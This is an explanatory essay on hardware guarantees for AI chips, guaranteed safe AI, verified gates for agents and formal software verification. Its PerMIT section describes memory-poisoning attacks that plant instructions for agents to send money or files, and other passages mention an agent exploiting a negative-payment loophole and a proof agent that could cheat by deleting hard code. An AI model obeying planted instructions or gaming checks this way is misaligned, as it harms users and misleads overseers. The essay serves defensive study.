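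After TEE.fail, several services began accepting only chips in well-guarded buildings, but this means trusting the building's owner again. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors, suppliers and the police among those who might install an interposer. The hardware still makes spying harder, because an operator who wants to use an interposer has to send someone to the server and risk being reported.

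*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) suggests supporting both Intel and AMD, so that a compromise of one company's supply chain does not invalidate the other's attestations. This helps less against flaws both companies' hardware shares, such as the missing freshness guarantee behind DDRop.

The problem is worst when governments want to check each other's AI projects, because the country under inspection would own the chips, employ the guards and be able to spend far more than $159 on an attack.

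### Chips that refuse to break rules

Attestation gives a client information to act on. Tegmark and Omohundro want *provably compliant hardware*, which would itself block any controlled action that lacks a valid proof or signature. The rules for changing the rules, such as a voting procedure, would also be written in formal language.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that erase the chip's keys if they detect the owner opening the case. A laboratory machine could also destroy dangerous materials. They acknowledge that this lets a saboteur disable the machine by setting off the sensors on purpose.

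No such hardware exists, and they list its main components as research problems. One problem is proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and another is finding flaws that someone added during manufacture. Researchers have shown that a tiny hidden component can store charge each time the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually open a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover that component.

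Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, give a more detailed plan for AI chips, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It has three main elements:

- **A guarantee processor.** This small, open-source processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect, encrypt and sign whatever passes through, and can stop the AI chip from working.
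- **A secure enclosure.** The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share a sealed case. If someone tampers with the case, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.
- **Signed updates.** The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the agreed parties have signed them. It could also block the AI chip if no update arrives for, say, three months.

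An attacker would have to get through the case before installing an interposer, because the memory is inside it.

Suppose several countries agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, and the processors exchange signed totals. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach the limit after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The system could then halt the chips or stop certifying that the run was within the limit. Other countries would not need to see the model, the data or the exact total.

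*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that a seal that shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past use, but a promise about future use requires a seal that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. Otherwise, a government could openly break the seals and keep using the chips as it liked.

In April 2025, the complete system was only a design, though some of its parts existed. Processors could already produce attestations, which the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using to record how a model was trained. A prototype also measured a chip's power use from outside. No standard existed for tamper protection on AI chips.

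Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that building the system into new chips and waiting for them to replace old ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started immediately, large-scale deployment would have come between 2029 and 2033. Replacing a server's network card with a guarantee processor or changing the software built into existing chips would be faster, but both options are easier to attack.

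### Who controls the rules?

Today, a client has to trust a single manufacturer's keys and a largely secret design. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design, monitoring the factories and taking apart a random sample of components to check them against the published design. If someone had altered 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, which could be as small as the hidden component that worried Tegmark and Omohundro.

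The same chips could help a government spy on everyone who uses them. The designers reply that encryption and limited claims would reveal less than ordinary inspections do, and that a determined government can already conduct comprehensive surveillance. The second argument is weaker, because a standard monitoring device in every AI chip could make surveillance much cheaper.

Whoever controls the updates could also abuse them. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system would have significant potential for abuse, and propose requiring several major countries to approve every rule. They add that a version that only verifies claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone.

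Both safeguards depend on the update rules. If five of seven countries must sign every update, any three can block one. If chips also stop working without regular updates, those three can shut down AI computing everywhere. The design allows updates that change who must approve later ones, so five countries could vote to let just two approve future updates. Five countries could also turn a system that only verifies claims into one that enforces rules, if the hardware can stop the chips.

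The designers acknowledge limits that no voting rule would remove. A country that can manufacture chips could leave the agreement by making some without guarantee processors. If someone uses approved chips to search software for security flaws, the guarantee processor cannot determine whether they intend to repair the flaws or exploit them.

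## Can guarantees extend from code to an AI system's effects in the world?

People usually care less about a program's output than about what happens next, such as whether a reservoir floods or a patient gets the wrong dose. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 14 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a way to extend proofs to such effects. They called it guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

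- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which is a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

Verifying ordinary code already requires a specification and a verifier. Extending guarantees to an AI system's effects in the world also requires a world model, which nobody can prove correct.

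### Keeping a tank below its limit

Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank at or below 100 centimetres. Once a minute it reads a level sensor, and if the reading is 95 or more, it runs a drain pump for the next minute. The world model makes three claims:

- Inflow raises the level by at most 3 cm a minute.
- The pump lowers the level by 5 cm a minute when it is on.
- The sensor's reading is within 2 cm of the true level.

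The proof uses induction, like the one for the loop in Largest. Suppose the level is at most 100 at the start of some minute.

- If the reading is below 95, the pump stays off. The true level must be below 97, so after a minute of inflow it is still below 100.
- If the reading is 95 or more, the pump runs. The level falls by at least 2 cm and ends at 98 or lower.

In both cases the level is still within the limit a minute later, so it never exceeds the limit. The threshold comes from the bounds, since 100 − 3 − 2 = 95.

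The proof doesn't depend on where the water comes from or how the inflow varies within its bounds. It would still hold if an AI system decided when to run the pump at readings below 95, perhaps to save electricity, as long as a simple program always switches the pump on at 95.

Suppose a storm brings in 6 cm of water a minute. The level is 96.5 cm, but the sensor reads 94.5 cm, so the pump stays off. A minute later the water is at 102.5 cm, over the limit. The pump starts, but the water still rises by 1 cm a minute, so if the walls are high enough it reaches 162.5 cm an hour later. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the engineers assumed a bound on the inflow that turned out to be false, and a proof checker could not have detected that.

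A monitor could have detected the problem while the system was running. According to the model, three minutes of pumping lower the level by at least 6 cm. Sensor errors can hide up to 4 cm of that, so the last reading should be at least 2 cm below the first. In the storm, the level rises by 3 cm in those three minutes, so the last reading is at most 1 cm below the first. This shows that some claim in the model is false, and the monitor can call an operator or start a second pump. The water is already too high by then, but only by a few centimetres.

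### Dickson's objections

A tank is a very simple physical system. Later in 2024, Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of guaranteed safe AI and of Tegmark and Omohundro's related proposals. He argued that the systems people worry about most are far too complicated for this approach.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while physical systems are hard to describe completely in symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They established that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 per cent to about 40. Dickson also points out that no maker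 of self-driving cars can prove that its cars won't crash, despite a strong incentive to do so.

Dickson then considers the most ambitious examples in the proposals, such as a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that nothing it makes is harmful. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations modeled 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone looks even harder. A true statement can mislead people once somebody posts it out of context, so the world model would have to include the readers.

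Measurement is a separate obstacle, because even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that advanced AI will do much of this work. Dickson accepts that AI can help find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon produce the models and measurements. Human experts have worked on those for decades, so he doubts that adding many AI systems of human ability would change much. An AI far beyond human ability might produce them, but by then the dangerous system would already exist.

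Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular device is the machine described in the proof. The owner of a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. He concludes that physical guarantees would require intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

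### Bounds, probabilities and narrower claims

Defenders can answer that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model. The proof holds as long as the model includes everything that happens, even if it also allows for things that never do. The tank's model, for example, only assumes a limit on how fast the water can rise and doesn't predict its level. An engineer who doubts the limit of 3 cm can assume 4 cm and lower the threshold to 94.

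This caution has drawbacks. If the inflow might exceed 5 cm a minute, no threshold is low enough, and the owner has to buy a bigger pump. For a new virus, the only bound anyone could defend as safe today might be so wide that the machine would have to reject every unfamiliar order. The reply therefore works for tanks and power supplies, where engineers know the limits fairly well, but not for Dickson's hardest cases.

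Another reply is to prove that harm is unlikely instead of impossible. Suppose the inflow is irregular. In each minute of pumping, whatever happened earlier, the level falls by 1 cm with probability at least ⅔ and otherwise rises by 1 cm. Give each level h a score of 2ʰ⁻¹⁰⁰. A fall halves the score and a rise doubles it, so the average score after a minute is at most

⅔ × ½ × score + ⅓ × 2 × score = score

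The score therefore never grows on average. It is 2⁻¹⁰ when the level is 90 and 1 when the level is 100. If pumping starts at 90, the chance that the level reaches 100 before it falls to 80 is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024, because a higher chance would raise the average score above its starting value.

Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. As with other proofs, an untrusted AI system can do the search for one.

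Dickson answers that such figures are estimates, not guarantees. He is partly right. The step from ⅔ to one in 1,024 is a theorem, but the ⅔ comes from measurements, and a wetter climate could make it wrong. Still, engineers choosing a pump are better off with a bound whose assumptions they can read and test than with a guessed overall failure rate.

Defenders also complain that Dickson picked the broadest version of each example. The proposals include narrower ones, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Without simulating any cells, researchers could verify a program that compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences. This narrower claim is feasible because it leaves whoever writes the list to decide which sequences are dangerous, so the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

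Most of these objections hardly affect proofs about software alone. A list of numbers is already a mathematical object, so nobody has to measure it, and Dickson himself recommends that people continue to verify code. The only world model needed is a model of the processor, which engineers designed and documented, although attacks on secure hardware show that even this model can omit something important. The objection about identifying the machine still applies in full. Attestation and proofs of inference are attempts to answer it, and they are further along than anything comparable for a laboratory machine.

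### ARIA's programme

The British research agency ARIA set out to test guaranteed safe AI in practice, in a programme that Dalrymple designed and directed. It began in mid-2024, and its home page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running energy networks or clinical trials, under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a world model and a specification.

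The plan changed several times. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he probably would not have selected any team, because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

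ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that AI had advanced faster than projected, and that it no longer expected developers to keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

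The new direction is much closer to ordinary software verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, seeks three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each team would get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and work in eight-week cycles. It would build and verify software for six weeks, an independent team would spend a week trying to break it, and the last week would be for reviewing the attacks and choosing the next target. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

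ARIA limits its claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to a machine, and estimates that these account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The claim excludes, for example, attacks that rely on deceived employees or misconfigured systems.

Results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects has 22 entries, seven of them closed. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. None of this work has yet produced a certified controller that runs real equipment. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, updated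 after the call for those projects had closed, still listed the winners as unannounced.

ARIA attributed its retreat from physical systems to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure in modelling, so the retreat doesn't prove Dickson right. But because of it, the programme may end in late 2027 without seriously testing his main objections. Ammann still wants to return to physical systems as the tools mature. One design she describes combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. The possible applications she lists include water and wastewater operations, where the tank would fit well.

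### A verified gate for an agent's actions

Some guarantees about actions don't need a model of the physical world. An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends emails or makes payments. Between the agent and its tools, developers can put a small program, called a gate, that allows only calls that satisfy a formal policy. They can then verify the gate without verifying the agent.

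Suppose an agent may spend at most £500 a day, and only with approved suppliers. The gate keeps a running total called "spent" and admits a payment if

amount > 0, spent + amount ≤ 500, and the supplier is on the list

The total starts at zero each day, and every payment that passes leaves it at 500 or less. This holds for any sequence of requests, no matter how clever the agent is or whether an attacker controls it.

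The condition that the amount is positive is easy to forget. Without it, the agent could request a payment of −£1,000. The bank would presumably refuse, but the gate would lower its total to −1,000 and then allow a real payment of £1,500. A proof that "spent" never exceeds 500 would still succeed, so the specification has to be about the money that actually leaves the account.

Even if the specification is right, the agent could waste £500 a day on useless goods from approved suppliers. To prevent that, the policy would have to define which purchases are useful, which brings back the earlier difficulties. The gate also offers no protection if the agent can reach the bank another way. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, some of them in wrongly configured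 tests. A proof about a component does not cover errors in the configuration around it.

### PerMIT, a gate for an agent's memory

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a gate to agents that keep memories between sessions. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page, the agent may store it, and weeks later the stored text may cause the agent to send the attacker money or files.

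PerMIT divides the work between two language models. One reads the untrusted memory but has no tools. The other plans and acts but never receives untrusted text directly, only a handle, which is a label for a stored item.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a plumber whose account number is in an old email. The acting model calls the payment tool with the handle for that number. The gate displays the actual number, its source and the user's original instruction, and asks for confirmation. If an attacker has changed the number in memory, the gate displays the changed number.

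Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. *Action integrity* means that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. *Reasoning integrity* concerns text that the user never sees. Take two runs with the same starting state as far as the acting model can see, the same typed inputs and the same random choices, but let the untrusted memory differ in any way at all. Write D for the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and B for everything the acting model did. Then

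if D₁ = D₂, then B₁ = B₂

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something on the display. Both theorems hold for interactions of any length and for any strategy the acting model follows, so they don't depend on the model detecting an attack.

The theorems assume that the system labels the source of each item correctly, that nobody alters stored items and that the display is accurate. They apply only to runs that follow the modelled interface, so a bug in the surrounding software could break the guarantee.

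PerMIT treats a value as "trusted" if it came from the user or the user approved it, whether or not it is true. A user who clicks "yes" without reading can approve the attacker's account number, and both theorems still hold. An approval also isn't tied to a particular task, purpose or time, so the agent may reuse an approved account number months later without asking. It isn't tied to a position in the call either, so if a user has approved two account numbers for a transfer tool, action integrity doesn't stop the agent from swapping the sender and the recipient.

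A language model can make the decision at the gate instead of the user. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant a dormant instruction in one session and trigger it in a later one, and no attack succeeded. That result depends on the models' judgement, which the theorems don't cover, so a more persuasive attacker might succeed.

PerMIT also lets users share approvals. Once enough users have approved an item for a tool, others can use it with that tool without confirming it themselves. Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of spreading poisoned items falls as the community grows, under assumptions that include how accurately users judge items and how many fake identities an attacker can create. Lean has checked the theorems for a single user, but not this result. The Lean files are available on request until the paper is published, so most readers cannot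 yet run the checks themselves.

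## When is a proof worth more than testing and bug-finding?

A company that owns an image-reading library could pay AI agents to write proofs about its code, find and patch bugs, or write tests. The agents can start on the last two without a formal specification. Each option leaves the company with something different once the money runs out.

### What remains when the agents stop

Bug-finding produces patches and is often the quickest way to improve bad code. It now happens on a very large scale. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

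People still have to confirm and fix what the models find. In its own scan of open-source software, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 public fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

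When a search stops finding bugs, that doesn't show the code has none, because a better model may find more. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one by code review, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Later models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, which explains some of the improvement. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 still found none, Opus 4.5 one and Mythos 5.2 five.

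Testing leaves a collection of tests that developers can rerun after every change, and AI systems can help invent them. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers general rules a program should obey and tries them on many inputs. One such rule might be that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in NumPy and Pandas, two of the most popular Python packages. Using AI to improve fuzz tests while they run has been less successful. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* reports a negative result from one funded project.

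Even thorough tests can miss a bug that appears only after an unusual combination of steps. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in CGIF, a library for GIF images. According to Anthropic, tests that ran every line and took every branch could still have missed the bug, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggers it.

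A proof covers every input that the specification allows, and anyone can recheck it. No later AI model will find an exception unless the proof checker or another part of the trusted computing base is faulty. The disadvantage is that an unfinished proof may guarantee nothing, whereas a company that runs out of money halfway through a bug hunt still has the patches it has made so far.

### Why capable attackers change the calculation

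Suppose a library has 50 exploitable bugs. The defender finds and fixes each with probability 95 per cent, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding any bug that remains. Each original bug then gives the attacker a way in with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so

Pr[attacker finds at least one bug] = 1 − (1 − 0.025)⁵⁰ ≈ 72 per cent

If a better model raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining bug to 90 per cent, the chance of finding at least one also rises to 90 per cent, even though the defender has fixed 47 or 48 of the 50 bugs on average. This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same bugs, which helps a defender who searches first and whose users install patches promptly.

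Attackers can now exploit a known bug more cheaply too. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into complete control of the machine in under a day, for less than $2,000 in computing. On 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 produced two. The Firefox test removed the browser's other defences, and nobody has repeated it independently. Still, attackers can learn from a patch where the bug was, so users who take weeks to install it are in more danger than before.

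If the defender removes a whole class of bugs, an attacker can't find any of them, however capable the attacker is. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, which sells formal verification, argues for this reason for proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch them. But removing memory errors, one of the largest classes, does not require a full proof.

A C program can read past the end of an array or use memory that it has already freed. A Rust program that tries to read element 80 of a 64-element array stops instead of reading the memory past its end, and the Rust compiler rejects code that might use freed memory. The compiler in effect proves a small theorem about each program without anyone having to write a specification. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in five years, as its engineers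 wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages.

For a library that parses hostile files, such as an image decoder, a rewrite in Rust may bring much of the security benefit of a proof, and an agent can do it without anyone defining what a correct image is. Rust does not prevent wrong answers, however, and a program that stops on an error can still cause an outage. Code marked "unsafe" is also exempt from some of Rust's checks.

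Developers can also reduce the amount of code that strangers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how OpenSSH, a program for remote access, exposed 4,500 lines of experimental code to people who had not logged in, even though the feature was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH's developers released a version that made about 20 per cent of the code unreachable without logging in. This protects users from undiscovered bugs in that code.

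### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and Theorem tried to bring proofs to ordinary open-source software, starting from the fuzz tests that each library already had. Theorem sells verification to customers that include AI research labs, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the system, called OSS-Verify, turns a fuzz test into a theorem:

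1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux. It generates the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes without crashing.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
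4. If Claude runs into a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries again.

Claude could cheat at the last step by deleting the difficult code, since deleted code can't crash. The developers therefore penalise patches, give extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audit every patch.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and RBC-Ukraine reports a total of roughly 180 million. The work exposed hundreds of bugs, including one in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzing rarely uses inputs that large because running them takes too long. Writing a proof is therefore also a way to look for bugs, and it doesn't let the agent skip the tedious parts of the code.

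The theorems cover only sequential programs compiled for RISC-V. Most phones and PCs run versions compiled for other processors, so the theorems don't apply to them, although their users still get the patches.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test typically uses a library in only one way. They illustrate this with a small library that lets a program read a file in chunks. If a program asks for more bytes than are left, the library should supply only the remaining ones, but it instead limits the request to the size of the whole file. With a 64-byte file and two requests for 40 bytes, the second starts at byte 40 and runs to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end.

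The fuzz test opens the file, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining bytes are the whole file, so the mistaken limit happens to be correct and the proof succeeds. Any program that reads twice can still trigger the bug. This example is made up. Some of the real fuzz tests must cover more than the simplest case, because one of the bugs Claude found depended on the order of file operations. But the only way to tell how much such a proof covers is to read the fuzz test.

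Lim and colleagues propose replacing each fuzz test with one that covers every legal use of the library. The new test reads its input as a list of calls and makes them in the order given, skipping illegal ones such as reading from a closed file. An AI agent works out from the code and documentation which calls are legal. The proofs become much harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length and the data the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have published such tests for 29 libraries as a challenge to other researchers.

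### What the industry expects

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-chief executive of the start-up &Truth, told New York Times reporter Metz that the methods AI recently used to prove famous conjectures can also verify software. Metz writes that &Truth and its rivals are building systems that could do in hours or days what takes experts years, but he doesn't quote Barrett giving that timetable.

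Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company plans to check code in many programming languages and produce proofs that others can inspect. Ullrich (2026), a leading developer of Lean, announced in October that he had joined &Truth while keeping his existing job. According to Inc. Russia, an AI tool built by a researcher who has since joined the company completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. This is the most encouraging evidence for &Truth's plans, but Signal's protocol is a favourable case because researchers have studied it for years.

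Will Wilson of Antithesis, whose tests found further defects in verified code, is more sceptical. According to Inc. Russia, he also points out that a proof doesn't protect against failing hardware or users' mistakes. Antithesis sells a rival method, which runs a customer's whole system in a simulation, injects faults and can reproduce any failure exactly, according to its press release (AAP, *Jane Street Leads Antithesis's $105M Series A*). Engineers otherwise struggle to recreate failures that depend on the precise timing of events on several machines.

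Wilson's experience doesn't show that the proofs were wrong, because the defects may have been in code nobody had proved, as with lean-zip, or in behaviour the specification left out. Verified software therefore still needs testing.

*Keel* (2026) uses proof and testing together. Keel is a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran it and an unverified checker on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. Keel never crashed or leaked memory. The tests found five of the bugs on the developers' list in the unverified checker, including two that no other method had found. They also checked the Keel proof's assumption that the compiled C behaves on a real machine as the formal model of C predicts.

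But proofs can expose bugs that AI reviewers miss. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by Category Labs, describes several that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked in the Monad blockchain, which is Category Labs' own product. While verifying it, the company also found ways to make the software faster, because writing a proof requires working out which parts of the code are necessary.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers verification an important defence against cyberattacks but doesn't expect it to solve every problem, Inc. Russia reports. The theft of $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO in April 2026 supports his caution. Every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified, but according to Runtime Verification, the attackers got in through the ordinary computer operations around those components.

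Apple, which doesn't sell verification, has used it successfully on its cryptographic library. Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers are still cautious about updating the library because audits take so long. Comparing only first-time proofs would therefore leave out the continuing burden of updating verified code.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. Quentin Ochem, its chief product officer, had proved some memory-copying code seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the proof failed in the latest version of the prover. A new version may search for proofs differently and miss a step that the old one found.

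Ochem knew how to make the repair but kept postponing it because he expected it to take several days. With a few hints from him, an AI agent finished it in about an hour. He then had the agent simplify the proof so that he could lower the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Most of the time was spent running the prover, not the AI model.

This is one small case, reported by a company with a product to sell, and the code already contained notes for the prover on why each step was correct. But proof repair suits AI agents, which can work from the prover's error messages, as long as somebody checks that the specification hasn't changed. In a reported Lean verification of Move's borrow checker, Claude similarly repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while people devised new proof strategies, including one for function calls that took two days.

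The value of a proof also depends on how often the code changes. Suppose a proof costs $50,000, repairing it for each new release costs $1,000, and searching each release for bugs costs $5,000. The proof saves $4,000 a release and pays for itself on the thirteenth. If the code changes so much that each repair costs $6,000, it never does. (These prices are invented, and the calculation ignores the stronger guarantee, which may be worth paying extra for.)

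### What to verify first

The best candidates for proof are small and easy to specify, which limits the initial work, and stable, which limits the work of repairing the proof later. They are also widely reused, so many people benefit, and exposed to attackers, who will look for the rare inputs that tests miss.

| Software | Small | Stable | Widely reused | Exposed to attack | Easy to specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
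| Cryptographic library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File parser | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Web shop | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Recommendation system | No | No | No | Somewhat | No |

A cryptographic library meets every criterion, and a single flaw can do serious damage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge a certificate for a fake bank website. People still have to check what the proof covers. Symbolic Software (2026) found that libcrux's specification of ML-KEM described a different function from the one in the official standard. The mismatch went unnoticed because the developers had told the prover to accept the relevant proof without checking it, while their status page listed the module as verified. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*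 (Bhargavan, 2026), one of libcrux's developers stresses that such guarantees need to be stated precisely and announces that the documentation will be revised.

A file parser opens files from strangers, so the owner should start with memory safety, either by proving it or by moving to a language like Rust. For a compression library, there is also a useful property that fits on one line:

for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x

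A proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original rules out losing customers' data, although a library that doesn't compress anything would also satisfy that property. The proof doesn't cover malicious files that the library's own compressor would never produce, so those need a separate proof of memory safety.

Most of a web shop's code changes too often for proofs to be worth the effort, and many of the shop's failures involve other companies' systems. For example, if the connection drops just after a customer pays, the shop may charge them twice. Simulating faults is a good way to find such problems. The owner could still verify a small core, such as the rules that stop customers from seeing each other's orders.

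Nobody can write down what a good recommendation is, and the answer changes with people's tastes, so a company with a recommendation system learns more by trying different versions on users and measuring the results than by attempting a proof. It can still put a short verified program after the recommender to remove anything a user has blocked. The specification would be that no item in the final list is also in the user's blocked list. A program that always returned an empty list would also meet this specification, but the company would notice that quickly.

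The criteria can also conflict. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying web browsers and operating systems because attackers gain so much by breaking them. Both are huge and change constantly, so a complete proof would be very hard to keep up to date. Their developers can verify the parts that confine an attack, as seL4's developers did for an operating system kernel, and use safer languages and continual testing for the rest.
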